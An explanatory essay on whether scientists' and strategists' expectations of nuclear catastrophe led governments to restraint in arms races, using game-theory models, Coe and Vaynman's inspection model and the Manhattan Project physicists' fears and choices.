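# Expectations of Catastrophe from New Weapons and Their Effect on Restraint in Arms Races

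## What does it mean to expect catastrophe from a new weapon?

Many of the people who built nuclear weapons, or planned how to use them, expected them to lead to catastrophe. In 1960 the English novelist and former civil servant C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, called it a certainty that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years unless the powers agreed to limit them. Such forecasts matter because they might change what governments do in an arms race, where two or more rivals each build weapons mainly because the others do, or because they expect the others to. A frightened government might choose restraint, which means not building, testing, deploying or using a weapon that it could. It might also build faster, or start a preventive war, attacking now because a later war looks worse or unavoidable. In a private letter in the autumn of 1945, Albert Einstein wrote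 that fear of future wars worked "in both directions", as a deterrent and as a push towards preventive war (Einstein, 1945).

### Three beliefs that people run together

A person who says that a new weapon will bring catastrophe may mean that somebody is bound to build it, that an arms race will follow, or that the weapons will go off with catastrophic results. Someone can hold one of these beliefs and reject another, and their advice to a government depends a good deal on which they hold.

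Part of expecting catastrophe from a new weapon is believing that somebody will build it. In early 1939 physicists knew that a neutron, one of the particles in the atomic nucleus, could split a uranium nucleus, but not whether each split would release enough new neutrons to keep the process going. Many of them hoped that the number would prove too low for a bomb, as one physicist recalled in Physics Today (1978), but it was high enough. After 1945 the uncertainty was about when a rival would catch up. According to Krepon's history of arms control, *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts gave the Soviet Union four or five years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), and Vannevar Bush, a senior overseer of wartime research, guessed about twenty. Anyone who trusted the longer estimate could think the bomb terrible and still expect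 no arms race for a generation. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper article of October 1945, Einstein rejected one popular reason for such comfort, that no other country could afford the work. He argued that a bomb required materials, trained people and a decision, and that money was irrelevant.

Bernard Brodie, then a young naval theorist at Yale, assumed that more than one power would have the bomb but doubted that disaster had to follow. In his 1946 essay, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb* (2013) reprints in part, he argued that an aggressor would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours before losing its own. Even the winner would suffer worse physical destruction than any defeated nation in history, so no victory would be worth it. Retaliation would not have to be certain to prevent an attack. A good chance of it would be enough, or even just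 the aggressor's belief that there was a good chance. This is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making retaliation likely enough and destructive enough.

Brodie did not think that the bomb made war impossible. He wrote that it would encourage aggression if an aggressor could use it without fear of retaliation in kind, so the first task of American policy was to ensure that the United States could retaliate. *Brodie at the Beginning* (Krepon, 2014) quotes him objecting to the widespread assumption that war and obliteration were "now completely synonymous". His argument also implies that extra bombs bring relatively little benefit once both sides can retaliate. The two superpowers still built five-figure stockpiles, a size that Krepon says nobody came close to predicting at the outset.

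Einstein's position was nearly the reverse. He was sure that war would come if the great powers kept their sovereignty, but he did not expect it to end civilisation. He thought that perhaps two-thirds of humanity would die, and that enough thinking people and enough books would remain to start again. So even people who agreed that the weapons would be used could disagree enormously about how bad the result would be. Catastrophic use also does not require an arms race, since no other country had a bomb when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

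### Conditional warnings, fatalism and the word "inevitable"

A conditional warning is a forecast that catastrophe will come unless people take a stated action. Fatalism is the belief that catastrophe will come whatever anyone does. In the encyclopedia article *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) describes one version as the view that human choice and action have no influence on future events. He finds this view "barely coherent" on its face and suspects that it may simply express resigned acceptance.

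There is a very old argument for fatalism. *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) recounts that Cicero knew it as the "idle argument" because those it persuaded might give up acting. In the usual example, a sick man reasons that either he will recover or he will not, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Someone could reason the same way about a treaty, that it will fail if war is coming and that nobody needs it if war is not coming. Both versions are mistaken because calling the doctor may be the reason the man recovers, just as the treaty may be the reason war is avoided.

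People who wrote about the bomb used "inevitable" in both fatalistic predictions and conditional warnings. Einstein wrote, "As long as there are sovereign nations possessing great power, wars are inevitable." The first clause makes this a conditional warning, since "wars are inevitable" would be fatalism on its own. Einstein went on to say in the same article that the powers could still avert war if they moved quickly to put the bomb and their armed forces under a world government.

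Einstein's condition, world government, was a very large one, and in private he had little hope that anyone would meet it. Two weeks later he wrote that "unless a miracle happens," one could expect only bad things. He added that the individual was powerless, and complained that physicists wanted an easier compromise. Logically this is still a conditional warning, but for an official deciding what to do it comes close to fatalism, because it leaves nothing the official could do. Snow's condition, by contrast, began with a ban on nuclear tests, which governments could negotiate.

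The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, quoted in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox*, thinks that every prophet of doom faces the same problem. The prophet hopes to prevent a catastrophe but has to describe it as inevitable to frighten people into stopping it. Hans Jonas, an earlier philosopher, made a similar point: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." Jonas thought it deeply unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had turned out better, and Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith* cites this remark with approval.

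That defence is fair only if governments did what the warning asked, in which case the warning may have worked. If they did not, and the disaster still did not happen, the forecast was wrong, whatever its author's motives.

Listeners might also hear only the doom in such warnings. In 1950 four atomic scientists predicted that radiation from hydrogen bombs could kill off the human race. According to Time's *Cult of Doom*, David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, replied that such "Oracles of Annihilation" meant well but were spreading hopelessness and confusion.

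After the first Soviet test in 1949, many American strategists believed that communist ideology made a surprise attack nearly inevitable, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2013), summarising work by the historian Matthew Connelly and his students. That belief gives no reason for restraint, because it implies that the attack does not depend on American restraint. Believing that a weapon is certain to be built can have a similar effect. A scientist who is sure that somebody will build it may decide to build it first, while still believing that people can prevent its use.

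### The weapons

A fission bomb, or atomic bomb, splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms. Each split gives off energy and a few neutrons, which split more nuclei, and this chain reaction runs through the material in about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. Brodie pointed out that ordinary explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly. He thought the atomic bomb was different because it could do the damage of a long war in a few days.

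A fusion bomb, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission (atomic) bomb as its trigger. The trigger heats and compresses heavy forms of hydrogen until their nuclei join, which releases far more energy. A fusion bomb can be a thousand or more times as powerful as a fission bomb.

Aircraft carried the first nuclear weapons and needed hours to reach their targets. A long-range ballistic missile sends its warhead through space to another continent in under thirty minutes. That leaves a government very little time to work out whether an attack is real, and it made people worry that a surprise strike might destroy the forces meant for retaliation. Later missiles carried several warheads and released them one after another towards separate targets.

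Arms control means agreed limits on the number, kind, testing, spread or use of weapons, short of abolishing them. Krepon traces the idea to a group of thinkers at the end of the Eisenhower administration, around 1960, when disarmament looked impossible. They hoped to make the rivalry less dangerous while both sides kept their bombs. Arms control was therefore compatible with deterrence, and many people supported both.

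### Who the technologists were

The technologists in this history are weapon scientists, engineers, strategists and forecasters. All of them had professional knowledge of the weapons or of plans for using them, but their access to decision-makers varied.

Scientists mostly worked through letters, memoranda and advisory committees. Einstein could write to President Roosevelt in 1939 because he was famous. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck sent the government a memorandum against using the bomb on a Japanese city without warning. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took advice on it from a circle that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Los Alamos laboratory. Krepon reports that they found it unpersuasive. A warning could therefore reach the right office and still be rejected, in this case partly on the advice of another physicist.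 Scientists who worked inside government could also become less able to object. After twenty years as an official, Snow confessed, "I was losing the power to say no."

Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, prepared the picture briefings that showed President Truman what the bomb had done to Hiroshima.

Strategists began further from government. Brodie held no government post when he started his book within days of Hiroshima. By the 1950s civilians like him had a base at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. Wang, in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, credits them with much of the refinement of American nuclear strategy. Some also worked inside government. In 1961 RAND lent the economist Daniel Ellsberg to the White House and the Pentagon, where he worked on nuclear war plans alongside Robert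 McNamara, the defence secretary, according to Inference's *Striking Second First* (2019). It is less clear how far the strategists changed policy, and the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* gives some reason to doubt the usual claims.

After 1949, intelligence analysts and military planners tried to forecast the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would think itself strong enough for a surprise attack. They had routine access to the government because producing such estimates for it was their job.

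Many people who neither made the weapons nor planned for them also took part in the public argument and could shape opinion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* lists psychologists, sociologists, clergy and doctors among the "experts" of the early 1960s.

### Timeline

- **1939:** Einstein writes to Roosevelt. The letter, in the words of Time's *Einstein on Politics*, "helped set the atomic thunders rolling".
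- **1945:** The United States tests the first nuclear bomb on 16 July and drops two on Japan in August.
- **1946:** The United States proposes international control, which would put dangerous atomic activities under a world authority.
- **1949:** The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
- **1952:** The United States explodes the first hydrogen device.
- **1962:** The Cuban missile crisis.
- **1963:** The partial test ban treaty. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* suggests that the Cold War, or an important phase of it, ended here.
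- **1972:** The United States and the Soviet Union agree their first limits on long-range missiles.
- **1985:** Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declare that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".
- **February 2026:** New START expires, which leaves the United States and Russia with no bilateral limit on long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, explain.
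- **July 2026:** In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask for the means to slow AI development together, since competition presses each company not to slow down alone.
- **November 2026:** The American, Chinese and Russian leaders reaffirm the vow that, as Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out, dates from 1985. They announce no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

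### How to tell whether a belief changed a decision

Scientists warned, and governments sometimes held back. It does not follow that governments held back because scientists warned them.

The best evidence is a record of the deliberations made at the time, such as minutes, memoranda or diaries. It can show whether the people deciding had heard the forecast, whether they believed it, and whether they cited it to one another as a reason. Speeches and memoirs are weaker evidence because their authors had an audience to please. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, has released internal studies concluding that a nuclear war could never produce a "winner", along with evidence of leaders' "reluctance to accept or cause large numbers of deaths". These documents are good evidence of what officials believed, but linking that belief to a particular decision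 requires another document or a close match in timing.

Timing can at least rule out some claims that an expectation of catastrophe influenced policy. A belief formed after a decision cannot have caused it, and if a forecast came first but policy did not change, the forecast probably had little effect. The case for influence is strongest when a government changes course soon after a new warning or estimate and nothing else has changed in the meantime.

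When a government gives up a weapon, something besides its expectation of catastrophe has usually changed too, so rival explanations need close attention. The weapon may cost too much, the generals may see no military use for it, the government may fear retaliation, or voters may object. Dread of catastrophe explains little if the generals never wanted the weapon, and more if they wanted it and the government could afford it but went without.

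Truman's refusal to use atomic bombs in the Korean War illustrates how hard it is to attribute restraint to an expectation of catastrophe. Krepon is rightly cautious in suggesting that the photographs of Hiroshima "might have been one contributing factor". Truman's public reason was that the bomb would kill innocent men, women and children, and his private remarks after Nagasaki are consistent with that. But the Soviet Union had the bomb by the time of the Korean War, and commanders could reasonably doubt the bomb's value against troops scattered through mountains. Horror at what a weapon has already done also differs from a forecast of what an arms race will do, and evidence that one influenced a decision is not evidence that the other did.

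The hardest claims to test are those about wars that never happened. The Cato Institute objects that crediting nuclear deterrence with preventing a third world war rests on a "grand counterfactual", because it assumes that the powers would otherwise have fought. The same objection applies to crediting the scientists' warnings with the peace. Nobody can rerun the years after 1945 without the bomb, or without the people who feared it. Claims about a single dated, documented decision are much easier to check.

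## When does expecting catastrophe give a rival a reason to hold back?

A government can believe a scientist's warning completely and still build the weapon. The warning gives it a self-interested reason to hold back only if its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. A simple numerical game shows how much its restraint must reduce the risk.

### A worked game

Two rivals each decide whether to race for a new weapon or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Payoffs measure how good or bad the result is for each side, in arbitrary units. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains 4 by getting ahead and the other loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 2 through expense and tension.

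If the rival holds back, racing gives 4 and restraint gives 0, so racing is better. If the rival races, racing gives −2 and restraint gives −6, so racing is still better. Both sides therefore race and get −2 each, though mutual restraint would have given them 0 each. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop is worth little, because each side would gain by breaking it even if the other kept its word.

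We can now add a catastrophe, such as an accidental nuclear war, in which each side loses 100 no matter who caused it. A 1% chance of it counts as a loss of 1. Suppose there is no risk when both sides restrain themselves, a 5% risk when one races and a 6% risk when both race. Each side then gets 4 − 5 = −1 if it races alone, −6 − 5 = −11 if it holds back while its rival races, and −2 − 6 = −8 if both race. The table gives one side's payoffs for this case and three others.

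| | No catastrophe | 5% if one races, 6% if both | 5% if one races, 12% if both | 50% whatever anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Race while the rival restrains | +4 | −1 | −1 | −46 |
| Restrain while the rival races | −6 | −11 | −11 | −56 |
| Both race | −2 | −8 | −14 | −52 |
| Best choice | Race | Do what the rival does | Restrain | Race |

In the 6% case, a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, since 0 beats −1, and a side that expects its rival to race should race, since −8 beats −11. This is called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applies to disarmament. If the hunters all stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so a hunter who doubts his companions may go after a rabbit himself.

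With these payoffs, a side should restrain itself only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival will. At exactly 75%, both choices have the same average payoff. Restraint gives 0.25 × −11 = −2.75, and racing gives (0.75 × −1) + (0.25 × −8) = −2.75. A larger danger can greatly reduce the confidence needed. If the risk of catastrophe were zero under mutual restraint but 50% as soon as anyone raced, 8% confidence in the rival would be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) rely on this effect when they argue that inspectors could enforce an AI treaty without catching every violation.

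When the risk rises to 12% if both race, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Joining the race would keep a side from falling behind, but the added danger would outweigh that benefit. In the last column, racing is best again, even though the risk is by far the highest. The 50% chance of disaster lowers every payoff by 50, so the differences between them are the same as with no risk of catastrophe.

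### The two thresholds

Write p₀, p₁ and p₂ for the chance of catastrophe when nobody races, when one side races and when both do, and L for the loss it would bring. Let a be what racing gains, apart from the catastrophe, when the rival restrains, and b what it saves when the rival races. In the worked game a and b are both 4. A side should restrain itself in response to restraint if

(p₁ − p₀) × L > a

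and should restrain itself even against a racing rival if

(p₂ − p₁) × L > b.

If L is 100, each increase in risk has to exceed four percentage points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of thresholds for AI.

If neither inequality holds, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If only the first holds, it is a stag hunt, and if both hold, restraint is always best. If only the second holds, the game is Chicken. For example, if the risk is 3% when one side races and 10% when both do, racing alone is worth +1, restraint against a racer −9, and a race between both −12. Each side then wants to race if the other holds back, but not if the other races. Jervis points out that in Chicken each side tries to convince the other that it will not give way. The side that seems more reckless can therefore benefit from a shared dread of the worst outcome.

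Both inequalities depend on differences between probabilities, not on the overall level of danger. Someone who thinks their own country's restraint would cut the risk from 90% to 80% has a strong reason to hold back, but someone who puts the risk at 90% either way has none, however bad the catastrophe would be, because the expected benefit of restraint is zero. Fatalism therefore removes the self-interested case for caution, however sincere the dread. A conditional warning does imply that some action would change the risk, but whether it gives one power a reason to hold back depends on whose action that is. On Snow's view, only an agreement between the powers could keep bombs from going off, so p₀ is low, while p₁ and p₂ are both close to 100%. This strongly supports an agreement but gives neither power a reason to stop alone.

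People who say a rival will build the weapon anyway are often making a weaker claim than fatalism. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an essay on AI systems that design their successors, illustrates it with two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn it down. If one neighbour is already lighting candles, the other gains no safety by sitting in the dark and may as well enjoy some too. Because the extra candles add no risk, p₂ equals p₁, so the second inequality fails and L drops out of the decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of an AI race around this kind of cancellation. But the first inequality may still hold, and then both neighbours would be better off with no candles. The belief that the rival will race anyway is a belief about the rival's behaviour,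 so talking to the rival might change it.

### When the rivals do not see the same danger

So far both sides have agreed about the risk and known that they agreed. Suppose instead that one side believes the 12% estimate and the other thinks there is no danger. The worried side holds back and expects −11, while its rival races and expects +4. If the worried side believes only the 6% estimate and knows that its rival is unworried, it will race too. A warning that convinces only one government can therefore produce one-sided restraint or no restraint, depending on how much extra danger that government thinks it would add by joining the race.

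Both sides may keep racing simply because each misjudges what the other believes. Suppose both accept the 6% estimate, so that each would stop if the other did, but each thinks the other sees no danger. Each then expects the other to race, so both race, as they would have without the warning, and each gets −8.

Some evidence suggests that the superpowers were in this position. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, surveyed US senators and people standing in for the Soviet elite to test whether the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma. A follow-up, *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argues that "perceptual dilemma" is a better name, because each side most preferred mutual reductions and most feared disarming alone, but thought the other would most like to arm alone. It also draws on estimates by members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset of what American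 and Soviet leaders wanted. These estimates are useful evidence of how outsiders saw the rivalry, but rather weak evidence of what Soviet leaders preferred.

Jervis gives a reason to expect such mistakes. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Between the world wars Britain wanted a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure." But such a navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. Governments that do not notice this effect tend to read a rival's alarm as proof of bad intentions. When the Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth," reasoning that would make a frightened Soviet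 Union look the same as an aggressive one.

Officials can also omit mutual restraint from the options they consider. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

Understanding the security dilemma does not always lead to a better decision. Jervis argues that the British treated Hitler as a leader with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the causes of the First World War. Their policy was well suited to reassuring a frightened Germany, but Germany was not frightened. A state can make a disastrous mistake either by trusting its rival or by distrusting it.

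How disastrous it is to hold back while a rival races depends on how much a state loses by falling behind, which Jervis considers the strongest force in the security dilemma. Suppose that in the 6% case this loss is 2 instead of 6. If the rival races, holding back is then worth −7, compared with −8 for racing too. Restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does, although the risk of catastrophe has not changed. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could take a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. Jervis also recommends splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats on one.

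Expecting catastrophe strengthens the case for racing if a government thinks the harm will fall only on the loser. If the expected loss of 5 falls only on a side that holds back while its rival races, the lone racer is back to +4, the side left behind gets −11, and each side gets −2 if both race. Against a racing rival, racing is now better than restraint by 9 instead of 4. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, supporters of a crash programme warned that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Both camps feared disaster, but the supporters feared one that American restraint would cause. The same belief might lead a government that could still strike first to start considering preventive war.

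Rivals may agree that there is a point of no return without knowing where it is. Researchers have studied this in laboratory games about climate change, in which players spend their own money to keep the group from crossing a threshold that would cost everyone heavily. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups that know the threshold can coordinate to stay on the safe side of it, but coordination collapses when they do not. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* reports Barrett and Dannenberg's explanation that uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. A step over a known threshold would clearly bring catastrophe, but when nobody knows where the threshold is, each step adds only a little risk, perhaps too little to outweigh the gain from taking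 it. Players risking money in a laboratory are a poor guide to governments risking cities, but people who forecast nuclear war did not know where the threshold was either.

### Why inspection is hard to agree on

In a stag hunt both sides want to stop, and each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. The obvious remedy is verification, in which each party to an agreement checks that the others comply. Simple games leave out how this would work. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, finds that neither the stag hunt nor the prisoner's dilemma describes most international conflicts well. It calls for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority.

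Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let inspectors in. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it.

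In their model one state may arm in secret while the other watches. During each period a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state still detects it with probability τ. S is the total value that the two sides would lose if the deal broke down, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal can hold only if

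[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the expected profit from cheating. Take S = 20, G = 50 and k = 1, again chosen arbitrarily. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the watching state needs only about an 11% chance of detecting a failed effort. If the chance of success is 30%, the watching state needs about a 57% chance of detection. Weapons a state can build quickly therefore require much closer inspection.

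This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the watching state would learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both governments. If spies and satellites alone can provide the minimum, the two sides don't need inspectors and the problem does not arise. If inspectors could see the banned weapons and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and inspect. In that version, a severe enough conflict between openness and safety on just one side prevents a deal.

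Fear of catastrophe can make agreement easier in this model, provided both sides think the catastrophe depends on whether the deal survives. Doubling S to 40, with everything else unchanged, cuts the detection rate needed for the faster weapon from about 57% to about 7%. Governments with more to lose from a breakdown can accept weaker inspection. But this does not remove the maximum, and a government may still refuse inspectors because it fears the information they would pass on.

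Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding something. Most of the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime.

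Between the wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Armies could draw on conscripts, and air forces on civilian aircraft factories, so checking limits on them would have required inspectors. The British Admiralty opposed inspection because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard", and it was relying on other countries not knowing. The Americans worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about their defences in the Philippines.

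The best evidence for the theory is probably a Cold War negotiation in which the two rivals moved from refusal to agreement over the same missiles as the inspection plan became safer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to police a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. From 1985 negotiators worked out a narrower scheme, which included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned type without revealing the design of the others, and the two sides then reached a treaty. The safer plan may not fully explain the agreement, because Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

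Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of all global arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of those races, not how much arming the problem of inspection caused. They claim only that the problem probably explains a substantial share of the failures to limit arms. They chose the cases because they differed widely, which helps to show that the problem is not peculiar to one period, but three cases cannot establish how common it is. Internal Soviet records are also harder to obtain than American ones.

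Other explanations remain possible. Many people think Saddam obstructed inspectors so that Iran would keep suspecting he had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this because research by Gregory Koblentz found no evidence for it. For the interwar years, they found little evidence in the documents that governments had set out to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents of arms control have a strong case only because adequate inspection is dangerous. That seems too quick, since a legislature can reject a safe treaty because it wants the weapons or dislikes the other government. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) accordingly asks why adversaries negotiate at all before turning to how they could enforce an agreement.

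## What did the atomic scientists expect, and why did they build the bomb?

The physicists who started British work on the bomb feared that Germany would have one and Britain would not. As in the worked game, a danger that falls only on the side left behind is a reason to race. By 1944 some of the scientists had begun to fear an arms race with the Soviet Union instead, but almost none of them stopped work.

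### A bomb to answer a German bomb

In early 1939 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, found that uranium nuclei give off neutrons when they split, and he immediately thought of a bomb. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (Sherwin, 1989), he described months of torment over whether to work on it. He showed his calculations to his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein would not have done the work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat asked James Chadwick, head of the physics laboratory at Liverpool, to let him begin work on the bomb. He had persuaded himself that only a threat to retaliate could stop Germany from using one. In a later article, quoted in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he never imagined the Allies using their bomb, even against Germany.

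Two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, reached the same conclusion separately. Their *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) explained how to make a "super-bomb" from uranium-235, the light form that makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. They thought that about a pound would be enough, and that a bomb with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite would probably destroy the centre of a big city. They also expected the wind to spread radioactive material for miles. They warned that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would probably kill large numbers of civilians.

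They wanted Britain to start building it anyway. The physics was already in print, so Germany might be working on the same idea. No shelter could protect many people, so the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take several months even if all went well, so Britain could not wait until it knew that Germany had a bomb.

This argument depended only on the possibility of a German bomb. Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that Germany was building one, and thought that the idea might not yet have occurred to any German. They also believed that a separation plant could be too small to attract attention, so failing to find one would prove little. They suggested looking for clues, such as German purchases of uranium and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method. Two countries that reasoned this way would both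 build the bomb, even if neither meant to attack.

Chadwick had first calculated that a bomb would need nearly a ton of uranium-235, far more than anyone could separate. He distrusted the American measurement behind this calculation and began his own experiments in January 1940. They showed that fast neutrons split uranium-235 three or four times as readily as the American measurement implied, though less readily than Frisch and Peierls had guessed. In *James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969) he recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "inevitable". He believed that other physicists would have the same ideas and that sooner or later some country would act on them. He began taking sleeping pills and was still taking them every night twenty-eight years later. By the time he told this story several countries had built the bomb, which may have made his early certainty seem greater than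 it was. Still, the belief explains how he could dread the weapon and keep working on it, since Britain could not make itself safe by stopping if another country would build the bomb anyway.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested a possible catastrophe that would have struck the bomb's builders as soon as it went off. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), his colleague Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, was worried enough to say that all work should stop if there were even the slightest chance of it.

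A nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere only if hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. Three Manhattan Project scientists concluded in a 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the losses would always be larger and the burning would die out. Their margin of safety, the ratio of losses to gains, shrank as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees, but only a bomb far larger than any they were considering could produce such a temperature. Even with a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, they expected a further kind of energy loss to stop the reaction.

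A report written in 1946 could not have reassured the builders before the first test, which took place in July 1945. HotAir dates the report to six months before the test, which is probably a mistake. The report summarised earlier calculations, but it is poor evidence of how thorough the checks were before the test.

The best-known story about Compton is that he would accept a risk of up to three in a million. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's account of a conversation with him, published in 1959, and there are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck was writing long after the event, and in HotAir's version, which also relies on her, Compton rejects any chance at all. The calculation also compared energy gained with energy lost, which gives a margin of safety rather than a probability, so the figure could not have come directly from it. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that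 igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. Compton or Buck may have turned a phrase like that into a number.

Compton's reported attitude makes sense whatever number he had in mind, because a burning atmosphere would have killed everyone, including the side that won the race. He reportedly thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. In the worked game, he would have held back even against a rival who was racing. The physicists could also settle by calculation whether the atmosphere would ignite before they tested anything, which was not possible for the danger of a post-war arms race.

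### Bohr's attempt to start talks with Moscow

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the project when he reached England. In lectures printed in The New York Review of Books, Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr was certain the wartime alliance would not last into the peace as things stood, and so foresaw an enormous arms race. Bohr also thought that so great a common danger could bring the rivals together. In *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) published parts of his July 1944 memorandum for Roosevelt, in which he warned that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might matter less than a "perpetual menace to human security".

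Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to raise the matter with the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished. They could do this without revealing how to make it, by asking what each country would do if the well-known possibilities of nuclear physics became real, and what concessions it would make on openness and inspection. Bohr argued that only this kind of discussion would let each side judge whether the others were sincere. It was a sensible way to find out whether a rival would accept mutual restraint. He also thought that an offer made once preparations for a race were well advanced would look like an attempt at coercion.

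Bohr put the case to both leaders in person. His meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. By Oppenheimer's account, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt gave Bohr a long and friendly hearing in August. Three weeks later the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed". They also agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration", and that someone should make enquiries about Bohr's activities (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*).

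Oppenheimer thought they had completely misunderstood Bohr, who wanted to approach Stalin privately before any public announcement. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Byers (2002) describes Bohr's plan as openly sharing the technology with all nations, but Bohr's own memoranda support Oppenheimer's version.

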